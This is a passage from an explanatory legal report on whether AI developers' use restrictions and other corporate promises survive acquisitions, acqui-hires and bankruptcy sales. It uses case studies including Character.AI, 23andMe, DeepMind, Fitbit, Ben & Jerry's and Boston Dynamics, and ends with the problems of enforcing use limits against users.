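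California law may differ. According to a second analysis on JD Supra, *Meso Scale* did not affect *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991), in which a federal court in California treated a reverse triangular merger as an assignment under that state's law. Several leading AI developers are based in California, so a licensor's rights could depend on which state's law the contract selects.

The law firm Morgan Lewis concluded that people drafting licences should not rely too much on anti-assignment clauses. A change-of-control clause lets the other party object or cancel when a new owner takes over, whatever form the deal takes. With such a clause, the university could cancel its licence if a weapons manufacturer bought the developer. The hospital group would gain less, because cancelling its contract would also end the developer's promise to stay out of military work.

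### Asset sales

In an asset sale, the parties list what the buyer will take, so the buyer could take the models, the code and most of the customer contracts but leave out the hospital group's. The developer would still be bound by its promise to the hospital group but would no longer have any models to supply. Courts sometimes hold a buyer to the seller's obligations when the sale is in effect a merger, but a sale for cash to an unrelated company usually does not qualify.

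The university is in a stronger position because, under federal law, the holder of a non-exclusive patent licence generally cannot transfer it without the patent owner's permission, even if the licence does not mention transfers. If the buyer needs the training method, it must ask the university, which can again insist on civilian use.

The use policy passes only as part of the customer contracts that incorporate it, and a buyer can move those customers to its own terms. If the developer has released an open-weight model, the licences it has already granted generally bind a buyer of the copyright. The buyer can enforce the use restrictions in those licences or waive them.

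| Transaction | Use policy | Hospital group's contract | University's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Continues | Continues, unless a change-of-control clause lets the hospital group cancel | Continues, unless a change-of-control clause lets the university cancel |
| Merger | Continues as part of the customer contracts | Binds the surviving company | Continues if the developer survives; otherwise the university may have to consent |
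| Asset sale | Passes only with the customer contracts | Passes only if the buyer takes it | Passes only if the university consents |
| Bankruptcy sale | Passes only with the customer contracts | The developer can transfer it or abandon it | Usually passes only if the university consents |

### Rewriting a policy after the sale

A use policy that passes to the buyer intact may not last long, because the right to amend it passes too. Under Anthropic's business terms, a buyer that took over on 1 March could post a policy without the weapons clause on 2 March, and it would take effect on 1 April.

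The buyer could not rewrite the hospital group's contract this way, because the group must sign any change. The buyer could offer a lower price in return for dropping the promise, or wait for the contract to expire. The university's restriction could last as long as its patent, usually 20 years from the application, but the buyer could avoid it sooner by training new models with a different method.

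### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Large technology firms can get much of what they want from a developer without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection remained a separate company and kept its customers and its chatbot, Pi.

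In August 2024, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with some of their researchers. Google took a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology and reportedly paid $2.7 billion, while Character.AI continued to run the app.

The old company's commitments do not follow its staff to the new employer. By hiring Inflection's staff, Microsoft did not become a party to Inflection's customer contracts or have to adopt Inflection's use policy. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but its directors' balancing duty did not extend to Microsoft. An anti-assignment clause would not help a customer, because the old company keeps the contract. A change-of-control clause probably would not help either, because nobody new controls the old company.

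Only the licence can pass a use restriction to the larger firm. Inflection, for example, could have allowed Microsoft to use its models for anything except weapons, and sued if Microsoft broke that condition. But the parties rarely publish these licences, and a developer about to lose most of its staff has little leverage to demand limits. The restriction would also cover only the licensed technology, not new models that the same researchers built without that technology for their new employer.

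In July 2025, Google hired the chief executive and some of the researchers at Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, and licensed the company's technology for a reported $2.4 billion. Days later, another developer, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Cognition, not Google, therefore gained control of Windsurf's promises to its customers.

Regulators can still treat such a deal as a merger. In September 2024, the UK's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, fell within its merger powers, although it cleared the deal. It examined competition and did not consider whether Microsoft should keep Inflection's rules on use.

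### What a bankrupt company can leave behind

US bankruptcy law gives a company much more freedom to drop its promises. A company in Chapter 11, the procedure for reorganising or selling a business under court supervision, can keep an unfinished contract or reject it. Rejection counts as a breach, and the other party usually gets only a claim for money. If the hospital group proved losses of $5 million and ordinary creditors received 10 cents on the dollar, it would get $500,000.

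The company can also transfer many contracts to a buyer despite an anti-assignment clause. Patent and copyright licences are an exception. Most courts still require the licensor's consent to transfer them, so the university could keep its veto even in bankruptcy.

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets free of many earlier claims. When Character.AI went bankrupt in 2026, its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed to sell or license substantially all its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as section 363 allows. A posted use policy gives nobody a property right in the model, so the court would have little to preserve.

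### The rule that protects privacy promises

Congress made an exception for published promises not to share personal information. In 2000 Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer records that it had promised never to share. Since 2005, a bankrupt company whose policy forbids transferring personal information to outsiders has been able to sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it after a hearing. Before the hearing, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises it on the sale. The court can then approve the sale only if no one has shown that it would break other laws.

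The rule covers only the policy in effect on the day the company files for bankruptcy, and does not apply if that policy already allows transfers in a sale, as many do. When 23andMe, a genetic testing company, filed in March 2025, it argued that it did not need an ombudsman because its policies did not restrict the transfer of customer data in a sale or bankruptcy. The law firm White and Williams thought this argument had a legal basis.

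### 23andMe's genetic data

23andMe held genetic information on more than 15 million people, according to the states' *Objection to Sale* (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2025). The company first proposed an independent customer data representative, then agreed in April to an ombudsman. The ombudsman's tasks included reviewing the buyer's security, the costs and benefits to customers, and whether the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy promises (Guerrini and McGuire, *The 23andMe Bankruptcy*, 2025).

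Regeneron, a drug company, announced in May that it had won the bidding for 23andMe with an offer of $256 million. Reed Freeman, a privacy lawyer quoted in Privacy Daily's *Privacy Questions Remain in 23andMe Bankruptcy Sale* (2025), doubted that regulators could hold a buyer to the old privacy policies unless the buyer publicly said it would follow them. Bidding then reopened, and TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million.

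The ombudsman, Neil Richards, filed his report on 11 June, while both bidders were still competing. He could not "conclude with certainty" that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's policy and statements, and he recommended asking customers for separate consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025).

Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June without requiring that consent. He found that the sale did not breach the existing privacy policies (Dinzeo, *Bankruptcy judge signs off on 23andMe genetic data sale*, 2025). He called the sale of genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers had not banned it (MPR News, *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe*, 2025).

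TTAM, the buyer, said it would honour the existing policies, including customers' rights to delete their data and opt out of research. 23andMe's customers were to get an email at least two business days before the sale closed. Newser's *Sale of 23andMe Will Go Forward* reports that 27 states and the District of Columbia had sued to block a sale without customers' consent, and that many of their objections had been resolved by the time Walsh ruled. MedTech Dive reports that California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still objected because TTAM's purchase did not depend on every customer opting in. California asked for an emergency stay, but a federal appeals court refused and the sale closed in July, according to Paul, Weiss, a law firm that worked on the sale.

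Because of the privacy rule and the states' objections, customers got an independent investigation and a buyer that publicly adopted the old policies. But their only choice before the sale was to delete their data. TTAM could change the policies later, within the limits of consumer and genetic privacy law.

### Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven families had sued the company over suicides or mental health harms that they attributed to its chatbots.

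Character.AI had made inconsistent promises about users' data. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the states quoted to the court a sentence from the company's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if the company was sold. Its chatbot told users that it would not share their conversations without "explicit permission".

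The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". It also noted that Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, while trying to sell its assets, and wanted the company to show how earlier versions had differed. Because of the rule's cut-off date, a company that loosens its privacy policy shortly before filing may face a weaker test in court.

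The Trustee and 40 attorneys general, from 39 states and the District of Columbia, asked for an ombudsman. Character.AI replied that its policy already permitted the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reported that he also indicated he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules. By the end of November the court had ordered an ombudsman, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

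The states had set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's draft contract for bidders contained none of them. On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the initial bidder for the platform, with a bid of $10 million in cash plus certain liabilities. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bid.

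In the contract signed on 16 November, Character.AI made statements about user consent, age checks and minors, but these lapsed when the sale closed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also required a court order that would let the data move without users' further consent and would impose no duties the buyer had not accepted. The buyer could therefore have refused to complete the purchase if the judge had added the states' conditions against its wishes.

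On 24 November a larger coalition of 42 attorneys general announced its opposition to the sale, which covered more than 21 million US accounts, about a tenth of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the coalition's argument that state law bars the company from selling chats that users created as minors or that contain sensitive data. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale of the models as well as the data, because the company might have built the models from data it had no right to use.

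Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the technology. Like Google two years earlier, Disney would get technology without taking over the app or the promises made to its users.

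The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts or associated data of users under 18 would go to the buyer. The attorneys general had made this one of their main demands, so their pressure probably helped. The announcement described the buyer as committed to Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", but a public pledge is much easier to drop than a term in the court's order. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

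### Use restrictions have no similar protection

The privacy rule covers personal information, so it would not protect a ban on weapons work. If a bankrupt developer sold its models to a defence contractor, an ombudsman might report on what would happen to customers' account data, but nobody would have to report on whether the ban would survive. The developer would also face pressure to get the best price for its creditors, and a buyer with military customers might well offer more than other bidders.

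There would also be fewer people to object. 23andMe and Character.AI had made promises to millions of people, and state attorneys general could use privacy and consumer laws to defend them. A developer makes no promise to the people its weapons ban protects, many of whom may live in other countries.

A restriction is more likely to survive a sale if the law also requires it. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The November sale contract did not require the buyer to keep that restriction. But the attorneys general argued that anyone taking over the platform had to provide the safeguards in state laws on companion chatbots, and those laws apply to any operator, whatever it agreed to when it bought the business.

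Bankruptcy law also gives charitable purposes some protection, because a bankrupt nonprofit must follow state charity law when it transfers property. This could matter if the OpenAI Foundation went bankrupt, but it would not apply directly if the for-profit company beneath it sold OpenAI's models.

A developer's founders could get stronger protection by copying the university's position. Before raising money, they could put ownership of the models in a separate trust or nonprofit, which would license them to the company for every use except weapons. A bankrupt company can sell only the rights it has, so it could not sell a buyer the right to use the models for weapons. The buyer would probably also need the owner's consent to take over the licence. Investors would dislike this because the company would not own its most valuable asset. The owner could also still agree to lift the ban.

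## What became of promises made when technology firms were bought

Founders who sell a company more often rely on a promise from the buyer than on a separate trust. DeepMind's founders asked Google to keep their AI out of military work. WhatsApp's founders told users that nothing would change under Facebook, but Facebook changed WhatsApp's privacy terms within three years. The owners of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker, negotiated an independent board to protect its social mission. The board lasted 25 years, until a new parent company imposed term limits and the independent members left.

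In most of these cases, the people who cared about the promise could not enforce it after the sale. Google's promise about Fitbit users' health data is different, because the European Commission can fine Google for breaking it.

### DeepMind's terms with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for about $500 million. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported that the deal was conditional on Google creating an ethics board. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, told the journalist Steven Levy a year later that the terms also ruled out military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology.

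DeepMind's founders may have accepted a lower price to get these terms. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who was not in the negotiations, said Google's offer "wasn’t the best one on the table in pure financial terms", according to the Oxford Martin School. He thought DeepMind chose Google partly because of the ethics board. In a cash sale, a listed Delaware company's board usually could not accept a lower offer for that reason.

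Google never published the terms of its DeepMind acquisition or named the ethics board's members. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's 1843 magazine that a separate agreement gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. The founders were probably the only people who could have enforced the term on military use, and after the sale they worked for Google.

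DeepMind also sought more independence from Google through a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because it thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the talks, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined unit builds the Gemini models. Nearly 200 of the unit's employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts. In December 2025 the US Department of War launched its GenAI.mil platform with Gemini as its first model.

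DeepMind, which had asked for a ban on military use, was now making a model for the US military. This may not have breached the 2014 terms. They might have covered only the technology DeepMind had when Google bought it, or the founders might have waived them. Outsiders cannot tell without the text of the terms, and they would have no right to sue over a breach.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's AI Principles came from a dispute with its staff. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles, including a list of applications the company would not pursue.

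*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) described the four items as weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravene international law. The original wording was narrower on the first two, covering weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military on matters such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, without changing the principles.

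The list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, and Google removed it on 4 February. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that a spokesperson answered questions about the change by sending reporters a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". Hassabis, who had described the military ban in DeepMind's sale terms ten years earlier, co-wrote the post.

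Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a political motive but does not prove one, since Google's competitors were also loosening their rules on military work. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by a privacy group, objected that the replacement language was vague enough to permit military weapons and surveillance.

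In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google an AI agreement worth up to $200 million, similar in size to Anthropic's. The Pentagon later tested Google's models as a replacement for Claude.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled Alphabet's votes and Sundar Pichai ran Google both when it made the pledge and when it dropped it, so a change of ownership doesn't explain why Google dropped the pledge. Only employees had ever enforced anything like it, and they now had less power to do so. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees over protests against its Nimbus contract with Israel.

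### DeepMind's health data

DeepMind made a separate promise to hospital patients. It had used records from the Royal Free, a London hospital group, to develop Streams, an app that warned doctors and nurses about acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients.

DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with Google, according to MIT Technology Review. In November 2018 its founders announced that Google would take over Streams. DeepMind also wound up the panel of outside reviewers it had appointed to examine its health work. The company said that the hospitals would keep control of patients' data and that the move gave Google no new right to use it.

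The promise to keep the data away from Google meant little once Google employed the people running the app. But DeepMind's contracts with the hospitals also limited what it could do with the records, and it could not transfer those contracts without the hospitals' agreement. In 2019 most of the hospital groups agreed to move their contracts to Google, but Yeovil, in south-west England, declined. Google announced in 2021 that it would shut the app down.

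The contracts let the hospitals refuse to deal with Google, but patients who had relied on DeepMind's public statements had to hope that the hospital or the regulator would object.

### WhatsApp's privacy assurances

WhatsApp, a messaging service, collected little information about its users and carried no advertising. When Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in February 2014, co-founder Jan Koum told users that nothing would change for them. In March he wrote that WhatsApp would not have joined Facebook if that had meant changing its values.

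US consumer law gave these assurances some force. On 10 April the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, warned Facebook and WhatsApp by letter that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises after the sale. If the companies used existing data in ways that broke those promises without users' clear consent, they could violate the ban on deceptive practices and an order that Facebook had accepted in 2012.

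On 25 August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other account information with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the use of their data for advertising, but could not stop the sharing. Privacy groups complained that this was not the consent the FTC had described. The FTC did not bring a public case over the change.

European authorities did more, but under different rules. Facebook paused the use of WhatsApp data for advertising in Europe after data protection regulators objected. In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the 2014 review of the purchase. Facebook had said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically, but the Commission found that Facebook staff already knew this was possible. The fine was less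 than 1 percent of the purchase price and did not cover what WhatsApp had told its users.

WhatsApp's founders also had a contractual protection. Brian Acton, the other co-founder, told Forbes in 2018 that he and Koum could claim all their unpaid Facebook shares at once if Facebook introduced ways of making money from WhatsApp without their consent. Facebook's lawyers argued that the company was only exploring such plans. Acton left without contesting this and gave up about $850 million. Even if he had won, the founders would have received their shares, but Facebook could still have gone ahead. WhatsApp introduced advertising in 2025, on a separate tab from private chats.

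### xAI's use policy before and after its sale

SpaceX bought xAI with shares in February 2026 and listed on the stock market four months later. This is the only case here in which a developer with a published use policy for its models was sold and its new owner then went public. But Elon Musk controlled both companies before the sale, so the person who could decide the policy did not change.

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from January of that year, was short and permissive. It told customers to obey the law, avoid harming people or property, and leave the model's safeguards alone. It forbade the development of biological and chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but not conventional ones. It also listed espionage, but as an example of illegal activity, so an intelligence agency acting lawfully could argue that the ban did not apply.

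The clearest difference after the sale is a tighter rule on sexual images. The 2025 policy forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". By 12 July 2026 it also named "undressing or nudifying real persons", according to *Provision record* (2026), part of ConductAtlas' database of companies' terms. But xAI had begun to restrict such images before the sale. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported on 15 January that xAI had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, after widespread criticism that Grok was helping users to victimise women and children. Public anger and the threat of legal action explain the new wording better than SpaceX's purchase or listing do.

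Other terms changed very little at first. After the sale, xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* were still a contract with the same company, and their list of prohibited uses closely matched the earlier one. A later version, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, replaced that company with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company based in Austin, Texas, which reserves the right to modify the terms.

The policy could also still be rewritten after the sale. A sentence telling users that xAI's policies "will evolve over time" appears in both the January 2025 version and the one that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026. Business customers must comply with the policy "as it may be updated from time to time".

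### Fitbit and a promise to a regulator

In November 2019, Google announced that it would buy Fitbit for $2.1 billion. Fitbit makes watches and wristbands that record exercise, heart rate and sleep, and Google immediately said it would not use Fitbit health data for its advertising. WhatsApp's users had heard similar assurances, and the European Commission did not rely on Google's promise.

In December 2020 the European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit on condition that Google accept binding limits for ten years. Google may not use health and wellness data from the wearable devices of users in the European Economic Area for advertising. It must store this data separately from its advertising data and let users decide whether its other services can use it. The Commission can extend the advertising limit by up to another ten years.

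An independent trustee with access to Google's records and staff checks compliance. If Google breaks the conditions, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Alphabet's revenue was $350 billion in 2024, so the fine could be as much as $35 billion, almost 17 times what it paid for Fitbit. The maximum fine Facebook faced for misleading the Commission about WhatsApp was 1 percent of its revenue.

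Google completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021, so the limits run until at least January 2031. The trustee reports to the Commission, not the public, so Fitbit users cannot easily judge how well Google has complied. Still, Google cannot remove the limits by editing a web page or reorganising its subsidiaries.

A regulator will impose such a condition only for a reason within its legal powers. The Commission was protecting competition in online advertising, where Google was already dominant and Fitbit's data would have given it another advantage. If a defence company bought an AI developer, a competition authority would have no similar reason to preserve the developer's weapons ban. It might even see the developer's entry into the defence market as good for competition.

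### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's is not a technology company, but when its owners sold it to Unilever, a British consumer goods group, in 2000, they negotiated one of the most detailed promises made to protect a company's purpose. Courts have examined that promise for four years. *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022), a court statement by one of the company's two founders, includes the merger agreement as an exhibit. The agreement created a board of 11 directors, of whom Unilever could choose only the chief executive and one other.

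Seven of the other directors, called Class I directors, would nominate their own successors every year, and Unilever's US subsidiary Conopco, the only shareholder, would have to elect those nominees. Conopco could remove a Class I director only if most of the Class I directors asked it to in writing.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the essential integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark or approving marketing material in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, made the final decision on the annual business plan, and could appoint or dismiss the chief executive after consulting some of the directors.

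Unilever's lawyers expected the arrangement to be permanent. Its chief counsel at the time said, "It isn’t like Unilever can run out the clock", as quoted in the Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

The first serious test came in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to end its sales in the West Bank, which Israel occupies. Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local licensee, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling in the West Bank. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue, with both Unilever appointees against. A judge refused to block the sale while the case continued. The two sides settled in December. According to the foundation's brief, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to fund human rights groups and Palestinian almond farmers.

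Less than two years later, in November 2024, the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had also suppressed criticism of President Trump and forced out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

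In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new listed company, Magnum, which became Ben & Jerry's parent. Magnum changed the subsidiary's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, including years already served. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that this ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Six of the eight directors had gone by late January. The two who remained were the chief executive and a Unilever appointee, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026).

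Magnum also stopped funding Ben & Jerry's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. The merger agreement had guaranteed company donations of at least $1.1 million a year, adjusted for inflation and sales, for at least ten years. After that, Unilever could object if the foundation's activities were no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it. An audit in April 2025 found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls at the foundation. In July 2026 the foundation said it would close at the end of the year (Alfred, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*). The parent company evicted the foundation's three employees.

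On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the Class I directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf (Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)). He acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board, but found that the agreement listed all the board's powers and did not include the right to sue (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026)).

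The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and can sue in their own names over payments Unilever allegedly owes under the 2022 settlement. Castel replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant, so the promise passed to a new owner, but nobody can now enforce most of it.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and said it intended to replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the company had appointed the directors improperly (*Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). A company spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement and that its leaders remained committed to its progressive values.

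### Why the board was weaker than it looked

Unilever made its main promises to the company it was buying. After the sale, it owned that company and could argue that only the company, acting through its own managers, could sue. A developer's founders could avoid this problem by making an outside charity or customer a party to the sale agreement, with an express right to enforce it and money for lawyers.

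The directors also held no shares, so they depended on Conopco to elect their nominees and leave the bylaws alone. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) described the independent board as "surprisingly resilient" and far more effective than ordinary contractual commitments. Within a year of that article, the independent directors were gone. Their control of the board was itself a contractual commitment, so it depended on their ability to enforce the contract.

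Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation are better placed in this respect, because each holds special shares that let it elect directors. But the Ben & Jerry's case suggests they should also watch for changes to eligibility rules, term limits and meeting procedures, which could weaken them without formally taking away their shares.

### Boston Dynamics and a restriction that lasted

Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, has had three owners since 2013: Google, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the South Korean carmaker Hyundai. When the company began selling its four-legged robot Spot more widely in 2020, under SoftBank, its terms of sale forbade customers to use the robot as a weapon or to harm or intimidate people. The restriction on weapons has lasted through the sale to Hyundai.

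Boston Dynamics defended the rule in February 2021 by publicly condemning an art collective's project that mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let people fire it over the internet. Hyundai took control four months later and kept the rule. Boston Dynamics went further in October 2022, when it and five other robot makers pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so.

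Hyundai's affiliate Hyundai Rotem makes tanks, which could have brought Hyundai into conflict with Boston Dynamics' pledge, but the pledge does not cover the rest of the group. Rotem developed a four-legged military robot with a different company, and South Korea's army began testing it in 2024. Hyundai has therefore been able to serve military customers without asking Boston Dynamics to change its rules.

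Boston Dynamics has probably also lost little business by keeping the restriction. It sells robots mainly for industrial inspection and warehouse work, and pictures of an armed Spot would frighten many of those customers. If its commercial interests change, outsiders cannot use the terms of sale or the pledge to hold the company to its rule.

### What eight promises can show

| Promise | Legal form | Who could enforce it | What happened |
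|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's technology stays out of military and intelligence work (2014) | Reported term of the sale, unpublished | Probably the founders | DeepMind's successor built a model that the Pentagon adopted in 2025 |
| Google will not build AI for weapons or certain surveillance (2018) | Public pledge | Nobody under contract; staff could protest | Google removed it in February 2025 |
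| DeepMind will not share patients' data with Google (2016) | Public pledge, alongside hospital contracts | Hospitals and the data protection regulator | Google took over the app; most hospitals agreed |
| WhatsApp's privacy will not change (2014) | Public assurances | The FTC, under consumer law | WhatsApp began sharing data with Facebook in 2016 |
| xAI's use policy (2025) | Terms that customers accept | xAI, against its customers | Tightened on sexual images; Musk kept control |
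| Google's advertising business will not use Fitbit health data (2020) | Condition of EU merger approval | The European Commission | In force until at least 2031 |
| Ben & Jerry's keeps an independent board (2000) | Merger agreement | Directors, on a few points | The independent directors had gone by early 2026 |
| Boston Dynamics' robots will not carry weapons (2020) | Terms of sale, then a public pledge | Boston Dynamics, against its customers | Hyundai kept it after buying the company in 2021 |

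On a generous count, three of these eight promises have held: those about xAI, Fitbit and Boston Dynamics. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true survival rate would run from about 9 to 76 percent. They are not a random sample, because journalists and courts pay most attention to broken promises, and many promises never become public.

The cases also differ from a developer's ban on weapons work. Three concern personal data, which has its own laws and regulators, and one concerns political statements by an ice cream company. Google's weapons pledge is the closest match, but Google dropped it without a change of control.

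These few cases show how a promise can fail. Ben & Jerry's had a detailed written agreement and directors willing to go to court, but these were not enough without a clear right to sue. The Fitbit conditions give an outsider the right to punish a breach and a way to discover one. That combination is a sensible model to copy, although one success cannot establish how often it works.

The broken promises had held for years first. WhatsApp's privacy terms changed after two and a half years, Google's weapons pledge lasted almost seven, and the Ben & Jerry's board kept its independent majority for 25. The fact that a use policy is unchanged a few months after a sale or listing is therefore weak evidence that it will last. SpaceX has owned xAI for only ten months, and Anthropic has been a listed company for less than three weeks.

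## Whether use limits can be enforced against users

A new owner can let a use policy lapse without changing it, by no longer enforcing it. An owner who wants to enforce it can close an offender's account if the model runs on the developer's servers. Once people have downloaded a model, the owner has to rely on a licence that a court might not uphold.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) examines the legal claims a developer might bring against a user who breaks its rules, and concludes that most would face serious obstacles. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its limits on harmful use. xAI has since filed such a suit, and other companies have filed related ones.

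### Closing an account

A developer that hosts its model can refuse to serve a customer, so it can stop a forbidden use without going to court. In January 2024 OpenAI cited its use policy when it banned the maker of a chatbot that imitated US presidential candidate Dean Phillips on behalf of a group supporting his campaign.

The developer first has to notice the misuse. Henderson and Lemley point out that this means examining exchanges that may be confidential, and that it is unclear how much of this monitoring developers do. A banned user can also return under another name. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they were using the answers to improve competing products, in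 breach of its terms.

Closing accounts works least well when a customer runs the model inside its own secure systems, as the Department of War did with Claude.

### The weak copyright claim

Copyright would be a developer's strongest legal tool because it applies even to people who never agreed to any terms. The owner can ask a court to stop the infringement and, if it registered the work in time, can also claim up to $150,000 for wilful infringement without proving a loss.

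Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers own a copyright in their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. US copyright protects works by human authors, but an automated process sets the weights, and people choose only the data and the training methods. Weights also work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not cover procedures.

A developer could argue that weights are like object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, which copyright protects even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They cite no US ruling on weights, so their answer is a reasoned prediction.

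A developer's claim to its models' outputs is no better. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist and said it would not register material that a machine had produced without human authorship. Most developers' own terms give up any claim to the outputs. The software that runs a model is probably copyrightable, but users can usually replace it.

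### What a contract claim has to overcome

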